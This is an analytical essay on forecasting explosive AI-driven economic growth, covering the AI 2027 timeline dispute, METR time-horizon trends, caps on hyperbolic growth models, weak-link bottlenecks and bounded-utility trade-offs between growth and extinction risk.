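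Using a probability "by 2100" as the weight in a 30-year forecast is also a mistake. If we spread Davidson's 10 percent evenly over the 80 years to 2100, only 3.75 percent falls in any 30-year period, and a take-off within that period leaves less than 30 years of fast growth. If growth jumps from 2 to 30 percent at the take-off, mean output after 30 years is about 15 times its starting level, compared with 264 times if we put the whole 10 percent on an explosion that starts immediately.

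### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027, along with a forecast of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the group's models extended the trend in *time horizons*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to finish it. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, in this case 80 percent.

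The forecasters put a 45 percent weight on superexponential growth in the time horizon, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. The first doubling took 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches infinity around January 2029, even before any allowance for AI speeding up AI research.

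In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal pointed out that this date doesn't depend on where the curve starts. Even if AI systems could manage only nanosecond-long tasks in 2025, the curve would reach infinity on the same day. The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the systems already are.

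They also disagreed about infinite time horizons. The forecasters argued that a system better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such a system is possible with finite computing power, the curve must eventually become vertical. They added that very long tasks mostly require planning and correcting mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another. titotal doubted that longer tasks get easier for AI in this way, because AI has far fewer worked examples of them to learn from.

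titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three parameters, to the 11 data points then available. The curves fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months, so the data could not settle which to use. The hyperbola had the same problem, even with more data.

Fixing one programming error that titotal found moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. After all the fixes and improvements, including those prompted by another critic, one forecaster's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. But the forecasters did not lower the 45 percent weight, and said on reflection that it should have been higher. Checking the code improved the forecast a lot but couldn't resolve a disagreement about which curve is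 plausible.

### Faster software progress and the growth of output

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take people up to 27 hours. The doubling rate seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

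The AI 2027 curve implies an average doubling time of about 3.6 months between April 2025 and November 2026. A plain exponential with a 3.6-month doubling time matches METR's headline figure equally well, so the match doesn't favor the superexponential model. The comparison is also rough, because METR's figure uses a 50 percent success rate. By January 2029, the plain exponential would reach tasks of roughly 3,700 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, while the superexponential curve would be at infinity.

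There are signs that AI is speeding up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on a set of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026), with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck to full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, and thinks it may be less than a year away.

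None of this is yet evidence of explosive *output*. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold each year, and nothing in the world economy is growing at that rate. The time horizon measures the length of tasks, not their economic value or their share of all work.

The tasks are also unusually easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

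Bayes' rule gives the amount by which such news should change the weight. Suppose a forecaster thinks software progress this fast had a 90 percent chance of happening if explosive growth is coming and a 60 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 3 percent weight to 4.4 percent. To justify a much larger update, the forecaster would have to believe that fast software progress is very unlikely without explosive growth. Faster growth in output would be more direct evidence.

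### When the model itself may be wrong

Some forecasters have an argument that explosive growth is practically impossible, and would set the weight at one in a million or less. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that such tiny probabilities are rarely credible, because the argument behind them may contain a mistake. The full probability is

P(explosion) = P(explosion if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(explosion if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

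Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5 percent chance of explosive growth if it is. The total probability of explosive growth is then about 0.05 percent, five hundred times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

In the running example, this raises mean output after 30 years from 1.81 to 3.1, and the explosive model supplies 42 percent of the new mean. The explosive model would supply half of the mean at a weight of only 0.07 percent. To keep the weight below that, our forecaster would have to be more than 98.6 percent sure that the argument is sound.

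The same reasoning applies to models that make an explosion almost certain. If we give Roodman's model a 10 percent chance of having the right structure, and keep our 3 percent for the case where it doesn't, the probability of an explosion is 12.7 percent. The 1 in 10^69 has no practical effect on this result.

The argument from model error sets no upper limit on the growth rates we have to consider. It is just as hard to rule out growth of 60 percent a year, which would multiply output by 1.3 million in 30 years. A weight of 0.01 percent on that model would add 133 to the mean, more than the whole explosive contribution in the running example. The formula also doesn't give the probability of explosive growth if the argument against it is flawed, so we need another prior for that.

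### Shrinking extreme estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for a correction that usually pulls the other way. When a rough calculation gives an extreme answer, a large error in the calculation is often more likely than an extreme truth, so we should move the answer towards what we expected beforehand. If both the prior and the error follow normal distributions, then

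adjusted estimate = prior mean + [V_p / (V_p + V_e)] × (estimate − prior mean),

where V_p is the variance of the prior and V_e is the variance of the error.

Suppose our prior for long-run growth is 2 percent a year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a model predicts 30 percent with a standard error of 10 points. The weight on the model's prediction is 4/104, so the adjusted estimate is 3.1 percent a year. At that rate output grows 2.5-fold in 30 years, compared with 2,620-fold at 30 percent.

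This result is less decisive than it looks because it depends mostly on the normal prior. That prior places 30 percent growth 14 standard deviations above the mean, giving it the kind of tiny probability that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distrust. Suppose instead that growth must be either 2 percent, with a prior of 97 percent, or 30 percent, with a prior of 3 percent. Treating the model's prediction as the same noisy measurement then raises the weight on explosive growth from 3 percent to 61 percent.

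I would also reject the 61 percent and keep the weight near 3 percent. The 61 percent assumes that the model would probably have given a lower number if growth were going to stay at 2 percent. But a model that assumes AI can replace workers will predict explosive growth whether or not AI ever replaces them. Its prediction is about equally likely in both cases, so it gives little reason to change the weight.

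The *optimizer's curse* is a related reason for shrinking estimates. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value from many will tend to choose one whose estimate is too high, even if the estimates are unbiased on average. Suppose ten projects would have value only under explosive growth, and a different analyst estimates the probability of explosive growth for each one. The true probability is 3 percent, and the analysts' errors have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 4.5 percent, which raises the estimated 30-year mean from 80 to about 121.

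Model error and shrinkage conflict less than they seem to, because they can apply to different numbers. Model error is a good reason to keep the weight on explosive growth above zero, while shrinkage has the most effect when applied to the growth rate. Cutting the weight from 3 to 1 percent still leaves a 30-year mean of 28, but limiting growth to 10 percent a year, as in the earlier check on caps, lowers the mean to 2.3. A forecaster with limited time would usually learn more from examining how fast the explosive model grows, and for how long, than from choosing between weights of 1 and 3 percent.

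## Deciding where the explosive curve stops

Hardly anyone expects output to become infinite, so a forecaster who uses a growth model that reaches infinity must choose where its curve stops to get a finite forecast. For example, a forecast might give 1 percent weight to the hyperbola that starts at 1 and reaches infinity in year 50, and the rest to ordinary growth. If output on the hyperbola stops at 10 times today's level, the mean in year 50 is about 2.8. The mean rises to 12.7 if output stops at 1,000 times today's level, and to about 10,000 if it stops at a million times. The hyperbola has reached its cap by year 50, so its shape no longer affects the mean. Its contribution is the weight multiplied by the cap, and the forecaster chooses both.

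### When a curve reaches infinity

Ord gives a general test. Suppose the capability of AI systems, A, grows according to dA/dt = f(A), where f is always positive. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the climb from today's level to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A(0) to infinity.

If this integral is finite, the curve has a singularity at t*. If the integral is infinite, A is finite at every date.

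Economists usually assume that f(A) = k·A^r. When r is above 1, the integral is finite and gives the singularity date from the first section. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the integral is a logarithm, which increases without limit. With this formula, any growth faster than exponential therefore reaches infinity in a finite time.

Other formulas fall in between. If f(A) = A·log(A), the growth rate is log(A), which eventually passes any fixed percentage, so the curve eventually grows faster than any exponential. But the integral is log(log(A)), which also increases without limit, although extremely slowly, so there is no singularity. This is the double exponential from the first section. Changing f(A) to A·(log(A))² is enough to produce a singularity again.

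Data from a limited period can't show which formula is right, because the integral depends on levels of A that nobody has observed. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. That looks like the start of a hyperbola, but if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure never reaches infinity.

### Why the feedback loop must keep getting shorter

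These equations treat feedback as instantaneous. In practice, AI developers have to design and train a better system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*. It ranges from seconds for improving the software around a model, to months for developing better training methods, to decades for developing a new way of making chips.

If every loop takes at least a day, only a finite number of loops fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite however large the gains are. A singularity requires loop times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Loops of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to one year. Loops of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, so they can't produce a singularity. The gain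 from each loop doesn't need to grow, as long as the total gain has no upper limit.

Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, speed is 64 times its starting level after four years and about 262,000 times after five. With a minimum of six months, it is 16 times after four years and 64 times after five. Setting a minimum doubling time removes the infinity, but the result still depends enormously on the minimum chosen.

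Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate until generation times were as short as possible, continue as a very fast exponential, and then level off. A forecaster would then need to estimate both the shortest generation time and the final level.

Even if a capability measure really does become infinite, output need not. Ord points out that METR's time horizon could become infinite if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR tests. That system might still be poor at other work.

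### How software can set a cap by accident

A simulation that advances in fixed time steps can't reach a singularity, because it behaves like a feedback loop with a fixed generation time. The true hyperbola becomes infinite at year 50, but simulating it in yearly steps gives an output of 18 at that date. Monthly steps give 126, and daily steps give about 2,400.

The time step has therefore acted as a cap, although whoever wrote the program probably chose it for speed or convenience. If the answer keeps rising when the program is rerun with shorter and shorter steps, the forecast needs an explicit stopping point.

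### Work that stays scarce

The most developed economic argument for a stopping point concerns *weak links*, tasks that hold back everything else when they improve slowly. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

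Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. Suppose AI performs tasks that now account for a share s of GDP in unlimited quantities, while the amount of all other work stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

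(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The table applies this formula to different shares of the economy. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 as their main value.

| Share of GDP in unlimited supply | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the share of software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (roughly half of all pay) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

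This gives a forecaster an economic basis for choosing a cap, but the cap depends heavily on σ. If people still do the work behind 5 percent of GDP, output stops at 3.6 times its starting level with one plausible-looking value of σ and at 8,000 times with another. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which is a related but different quantity.

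The formula also leaves out two ways for output to keep rising. People who lose their jobs to AI could move into the remaining work, and that work could become more productive. So these numbers are a better guide to the first large gains than to a permanent ceiling.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with AI speeding up research as well as production. If automation continues at the pace of the US private sector since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always perform some essential tasks.

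A model built around bottlenecks can still reach infinity, and whether it does depends on the last few percent of tasks. Evidence about those tasks may come very late. In the slower simulation, the paths with and without permanent human work are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

Some inputs other than labour will stay scarce too. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points to land and natural resources, which AI can't create, and to the slow pace of organisational and political change.

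### Slow adoption and the measurement of GDP

Slow adoption limits the growth rate, even if output eventually reaches the same level. A tenfold rise in output requires growth of 16.6 percent a year if it takes 15 years, 8 percent if it takes 30 and 4.7 percent if it takes 50. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most US firms used it little or not at all. The effect on productivity across the economy still appeared small. They finished most of this analysis in June 2026, so it describes an early stage of adoption, and we can't infer from it how long the rest will take.

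The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting huge investments in equipment, while understating the wider productivity gains. Companies often record the cost of training models as a running expense instead of an investment, which also affects measured GDP.

The choice of prices could make a very large difference to measured growth. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* reports a preliminary estimate that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing about 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality. Conventional GDP shows almost none of this growth. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, one more year at that rate would add about 20 percentage points to growth if statisticians valued the extra AI services at the previous year's prices. The same services would add far less at the new, much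 lower prices.

When the price of something collapses, its share of spending usually falls, so further improvements to it add less to measured GDP even if people value them highly. A forecast should therefore specify whether its cap applies to measured GDP or to some broader measure of what people gain.

### The argument for 4 to 5 percent growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, combine several of these brakes. They expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively, but consider annual economic growth of 4 to 5 percent over the next 10 to 15 years a much more reasonable baseline than anything above 10 percent. They call the uncertainty enormous and don't present the baseline as a forecast.

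They accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. Their objection is that double-digit growth soon would require five things to happen together:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, instead of shifting to goods that stay scarce.
- Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
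- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. If asked how much richer people will be in 15 years, someone might say twice as rich, which sounds like a lot but requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on any explosive model, although finding a level hard to imagine isn't evidence that it's impossible.

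Moll has also bet against very fast growth. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises within a single year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. One such year would settle the bet, so it doesn't test how long explosive growth could last.

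### Replies from people who expect faster growth

Requiring all five conditions to hold is too strict. Erdil and Besiroglu get growth of 30 percent a year from cheap AI workers and ordinary saving, with no improvement in technology, so the fifth condition is unnecessary in their model. The other four are also likely to occur together, so multiplying five separate probabilities would understate the chance of explosive growth.

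Erdil and Besiroglu also complain that many objections about bottlenecks and physical limits don't include an estimate of how much growth those limits would allow. If output grew 30 percent a year, a limit at 1,000 times its starting level would stop the explosion only after 26 years.

In the simulation in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent. This seems to contradict the 19 percent *total* gain that Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for a third of GDP, but part of the difference is timing. A 19 percent gain that would be explosive in one year adds only 1.8 percentage points a year when spread over ten. To sustain the faster rate, the economy has to keep automating new tasks or adding capital very quickly.

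Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) is also mainly about timing. It discusses a version of Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30 percent by that year. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links.

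In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu notes that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. But those countries could copy existing technology and buy existing machines, and their growth slowed as they caught up. Their growth is good evidence that an economy can reorganise itself quickly, but weaker evidence that the leading economies could grow that fast.

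I think the case for slow growth is strongest for the next decade or so, because adoption takes time and many tasks still depend on people. It is a much weaker guide to where growth would stop later. If growth were 4.5 percent a year for 15 years and 30 percent a year for the next 15, output would still rise 99-fold. With a 3 percent weight on this path, the 30-year mean in the running example would be 4.7, compared with 80 if explosive growth started immediately.

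### A later start and an earlier stop

Suppose output in the explosive model grows 2 percent a year for ten years, then 30 percent a year until it reaches a chosen multiple of today's level. After that, growth returns to 2 percent. The table shows the results in year 30.

| Explosive growth stops at | Output in the explosive model | Mean with 1% weight | Mean with 3% weight | Mean with 10% weight |
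|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's output | 12.7 | 1.92 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| 100 times | 107 | 2.86 | 4.95 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 times | 232 | 4.11 | 8.71 | 24.8 |

With a 3 percent weight, the ten-year delay alone reduces the mean from 80.4 to 8.71. The 1,000-fold limit has no effect in this table because output wouldn't reach it until year 36. By year 40, the limit would reduce the mean from 98 to 35.

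The stopping point can matter as much as the weight because the two multiply:

mean = ordinary output + weight × (explosive output − ordinary output).

Two forecasters can disagree tenfold about both the weight to give explosive growth and the level at which it stops, yet get almost the same mean. One who gives it a 10 percent weight and stops it at 10 times today's output gets a mean of 2.90, while one who gives it a 1 percent weight and stops it at 100 times gets 2.86.

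With a limit of 100 times, halving the explosive curve's weight from 3 percent lowers the mean to 3.4, and doubling it raises the mean to 8.1. With the weight held at 3 percent, raising the limit from 10 to 1,000 times raises the mean from 2.1 to 8.7. Testing only the weight would miss the range produced by changing the limit, which is at least as wide.

### Reporting a cap

A forecaster should state the cap next to the mean, along with when explosive growth starts and what happens after it stops, so that readers can disagree with any of the assumptions. For example: "We give explosive growth a 3 percent weight. It starts in year 10, runs at 30 percent a year until output is 100 times today's, and then falls to 2 percent. Mean output in year 30 is 5.0 times today's, but it would be 2.1 times with a cap of 10 and 8.7 times with a cap of 1,000."

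The cap also needs a more specific justification than "output can't grow forever", which supports every cap equally well. The justification could be based on an estimate of how much work people will still have to do and how much a shortage of that labor would hold back everything else, or of how much energy and land the extra output would need. If there is no good reason to prefer a cap of 100 times to one of 1,000 times, the report should show results for both.

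Where there is enough evidence, the cap can have a probability distribution instead of a single value. Suppose explosive growth, if it happens, has a 50 percent chance of stopping at 10 times today's output, a 35 percent chance of stopping at 100 times and a 15 percent chance of stopping at 1,000 times. With the ten-year delay and a 3 percent weight, mean output in year 30 is 4.1. The highest cap supplies 44 percent of the explosive model's contribution despite its 15 percent probability, so an unlikely outcome again has a disproportionate effect on the estimate, though on a smaller scale.

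A heavy-tailed distribution for the cap can make the mean infinite again. Suppose a model has already passed its singularity, and the probability that the cap exceeds c is 10/c for every c above 10. Caps between 10 and 100 then add 23 to that model's expected output, and every later tenfold range adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite. To get a finite mean, the forecaster has to choose either a highest possible cap or a tail that falls faster, and should report how much the mean depends on that choice.

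A cap on output doesn't limit the harm AI could do. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring its risks sooner, because damage to a single link, such as the financial system, can do great harm. An estimate of expected losses therefore needs separate assumptions about how bad the harm could be, even if the economy never grows faster than 5 percent a year.

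## Valuing the outcomes with bounded utility

A utility function with a ceiling limits how much good output can do, without limiting output itself as a cap does. If people with 1,000 times today's consumption are barely better off than people with 100 times, then how far explosive growth continues past 100 times hardly affects the expected value.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that population is constant and everyone has the same consumption, which rises in line with output. The assumption of equal consumption matters a great deal.

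### The standard utility function

Economists usually write utility as

u(c) = (c^(1 − γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level and γ is the *risk-aversion coefficient*. At γ = 1 the formula becomes 0/0, and economists use its limit, the natural logarithm of c. Utility is zero at today's consumption, so u(c) measures the gain from today.

The coefficient sets how fast extra consumption loses value. One more unit is worth c^(−γ), so each doubling of consumption halves the value of an extra unit at γ = 1 and quarters it at γ = 2. To see whether utility has a ceiling, we can add up the value of every extra unit from today's level to infinity:

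∫ c^(−γ) dc, from 1 to infinity.

The integral is 1/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The largest possible gain is therefore 1 at γ = 2 and one half at γ = 3. Log utility has no upper bound, but it rises by only 2.3 for every tenfold increase in consumption.

A ceiling on utility can also have little effect in practice if utility approaches it only at extremely high consumption. To provide half of the largest possible gain, consumption has to reach 2^(1/(γ − 1)) times today's level. That is twice today's level at γ = 2, four times at γ = 1.5 and 1,024 times at γ = 1.1. At γ = 1.01 it is about 10^30 times, so the function behaves almost exactly like log utility at any consumption level a forecaster is likely to consider.

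### The effect on the running example

The table shows the utility gains in year 30 of the running example, where output is 1.81 under ordinary growth and 2,620 under explosive growth. The last column gives the guaranteed level of output that is as good as the gamble between the two models.

| γ | Gain under ordinary growth | Gain under explosive growth | Explosive model's share of expected gain | Equally good sure output |
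|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 2,619 | 99% | 80.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 100 | 82% | 8.1 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 7.87 | 29% | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 1.96 | 11% | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 6.5% | 1.87 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 4.3% | 1.84 |

With γ at zero, utility is output, and the explosive model still dominates, supplying 98 percent of expected output and 99 percent of the expected gain over today. Its share of the expected gain falls to 29 percent with log utility and 6.5 percent at γ = 2, not far above its 3 percent weight.

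The shares depend on the arbitrary choice of where to set utility to zero. The last column doesn't depend on that choice, so it better shows how much the explosive model matters. At γ = 2, a 3 percent chance of being 2,620 times richer is worth about as much as raising ordinary output from 1.81 to 1.87.

Extending the horizon no longer makes the explosive model dominate the estimate. With log utility, its share is 29 percent at every horizon, because the logarithm of an exponential curve rises in a straight line. At γ = 2, its share falls from 27 percent after one year to 14 percent after ten and 3.5 percent after a hundred, as ordinary growth also approaches the ceiling on utility.

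The forecaster's other difficult choices also matter much less. Halving the 3 percent weight gives a mean output of 41 and doubling it gives 159, but at γ = 2 the certain output that would be equally good is 1.84 in the first case and 1.93 in the second. Stopping the explosive curve at 10, 100 or 1,000 times today's output gives utility gains of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Even a curve that reaches infinity gives a gain of only 1, so a 1 percent weight on it adds 0.01 to expected utility.

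### Trading growth against extinction

The choice of γ matters even more when explosive growth comes with a risk of extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) calculates how much risk the growth would justify.

In the simpler of two models, society can run an advanced AI for T years. Each year of use raises consumption at rate g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. All the growth and risk arrive at once, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and survivors consume e^(gT) times today's level from then on.

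The comparison requires a value for being alive, so Jones sets the utility of death at zero and adds a constant to the utility of the living:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

When γ is above 1, ū is the upper limit on utility. Jones sets ū using evidence that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. This makes ū equal to 6 at γ = 1, 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3. At γ = 2, life today has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7.

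Running the AI a little longer adds consumption at rate g but puts lives at risk at rate δ. Society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption. Jones assumes g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, so the threshold is 10 years of consumption.

With log utility, a year of life is worth 6 + log c years of consumption. This reaches 10 when log c is 4, or when consumption is 55 times today's. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's.

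| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

A planner with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity, while a planner with γ = 2 would accept a 4 percent chance. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the stopping point falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so neither planner would switch the AI on. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the table shows how the answer depends on γ but can't be used to estimate the actual danger.

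People with different incomes should also disagree about how much risk to accept. Under the same formula with γ = 2, someone with half the average US consumption would accept a total risk of about 11 percent, because the extra consumption would do them more good than it would do the average person.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model spreads growth over time and allows 2 percent growth without AI. The extinction risk occurs once, when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if the death rate stays at 1 percent a year and if AI halves it to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

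| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, going from 10 percent growth to immediate infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. If the alternative were no growth, infinite consumption would justify a risk of one in seven, because it would raise utility from 6 to 7. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain, so the acceptable risk falls by half, to one in fourteen.

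Longer lives have a much larger effect because they add years of life, which extinction also takes away. The ceiling limits the utility of each year but not the number of years. Under Jones's formula at γ = 2, halving the death rate would justify a 26 percent extinction risk even with no extra growth.

Giving more weight to the distant future strengthens this effect. When Jones lowers the discount rate enough, infinite consumption and longer lives together justify a risk above 90 percent, even at γ = 3. Without longer lives, the same change cuts the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because more of the future is at stake.

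Population can have the same effect in the running example. Suppose we add up everyone's utility, using Jones's function with γ = 2. If explosive growth also made the population 30 times larger, the explosive model would account for half of expected total utility despite its 3 percent weight. Bounded utility may therefore not keep a small chance from dominating an estimate that also multiplies by a number of people or years.

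### A similar model with far smaller risks

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked a similar question and got much more cautious answers. They compare a world where people remain in control and consumption grows 1.75 percent a year with one where AI takes over the main decisions. The takeover leads either to immediate extinction or to much faster growth. The next table shows the highest extinction risk their planner would accept for 30 percent growth, with the future discounted at 3 percent a year. (They write θ for γ.)

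| γ | Risk accepted in Growiec and Prettner | Risk accepted if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

One sentence of their text misprints the 0.28 percent as 0.0028 percent, but their table and later discussion have the correct figure.

The last column repeats Growiec and Prettner's calculation with Jones's value of life, which greatly changes the result. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, which looks more like a yearly amount in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. At γ = 1.5, that ratio means people already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible utility, so even unlimited growth can add almost nothing. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption.

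Their answers above γ = 1 therefore depend at least as much on the value of life as on risk aversion. A reader who sees only "γ = 2" can't tell whether the acceptable risk is about 8 percent or 0.001 percent.

When γ is below 1, total discounted utility is finite only if the discount rate is above (1 − γ) times the growth rate. At γ = 0.7 and 30 percent growth, the discount rate must be above 9 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the AI future has infinite value and the ordinary future has finite value, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. At 0.2 percent, both futures have infinite value and the comparison is undefined.

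A planner who would accept a large risk of extinction for fast growth may still sacrifice a lot to reduce that risk. With log utility, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction if the only alternative were to forgo the fast growth. But the same planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of extinction while keeping the growth, because fast growth makes survival more valuable.

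### How much evidence supports a ceiling

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of γ above 1 because most estimates of individual risk aversion fall in that range. These estimates come from people's choices at the consumption levels they experience, so they can't show how much someone consuming 2,620 times today's average would value another doubling.

For example, suppose utility follows the γ = 2 formula up to ten times today's consumption, and above that the value of an extra unit of consumption falls only as fast as it does with log utility. People consuming less than ten times today's level would behave the same under either function, but this one has no ceiling. The gain from explosive growth in year 30 rises from 1.00 to 1.46, and the explosive model's share of the expected gain rises from 6.5 to 9.1 percent.

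The change makes little difference in the running example because log utility rises slowly, but it makes an unlimited difference if one of the models reaches infinity. A forecaster can therefore defend a low value for a 2,620-fold gain more easily than a ceiling on the value of any possible gain.

One argument for a ceiling on utility is that it avoids conclusions that are hard to accept. Jones shows that with γ at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, and calls this "unappealing". That is a reasonable objection to log utility, but it is a judgment about what we should value, which we can't derive from data on consumption. Any ceiling also has a philosophical problem, because even a huge improvement counts for almost nothing when utility is already close to the ceiling.

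### One person's risk and humanity's risk

Even if we knew γ for every individual, it might not be the right value for decisions about extinction. Jones's calculation treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but only the first could leave nobody alive to have children. Jones notes that many people think the two should count differently, which would justify more caution.

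Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for the difference. A population can recover from many separate deaths through reproduction, but not from one event that kills everyone. We might therefore expect people to tolerate personal risks that would be unwise for humanity as a whole.

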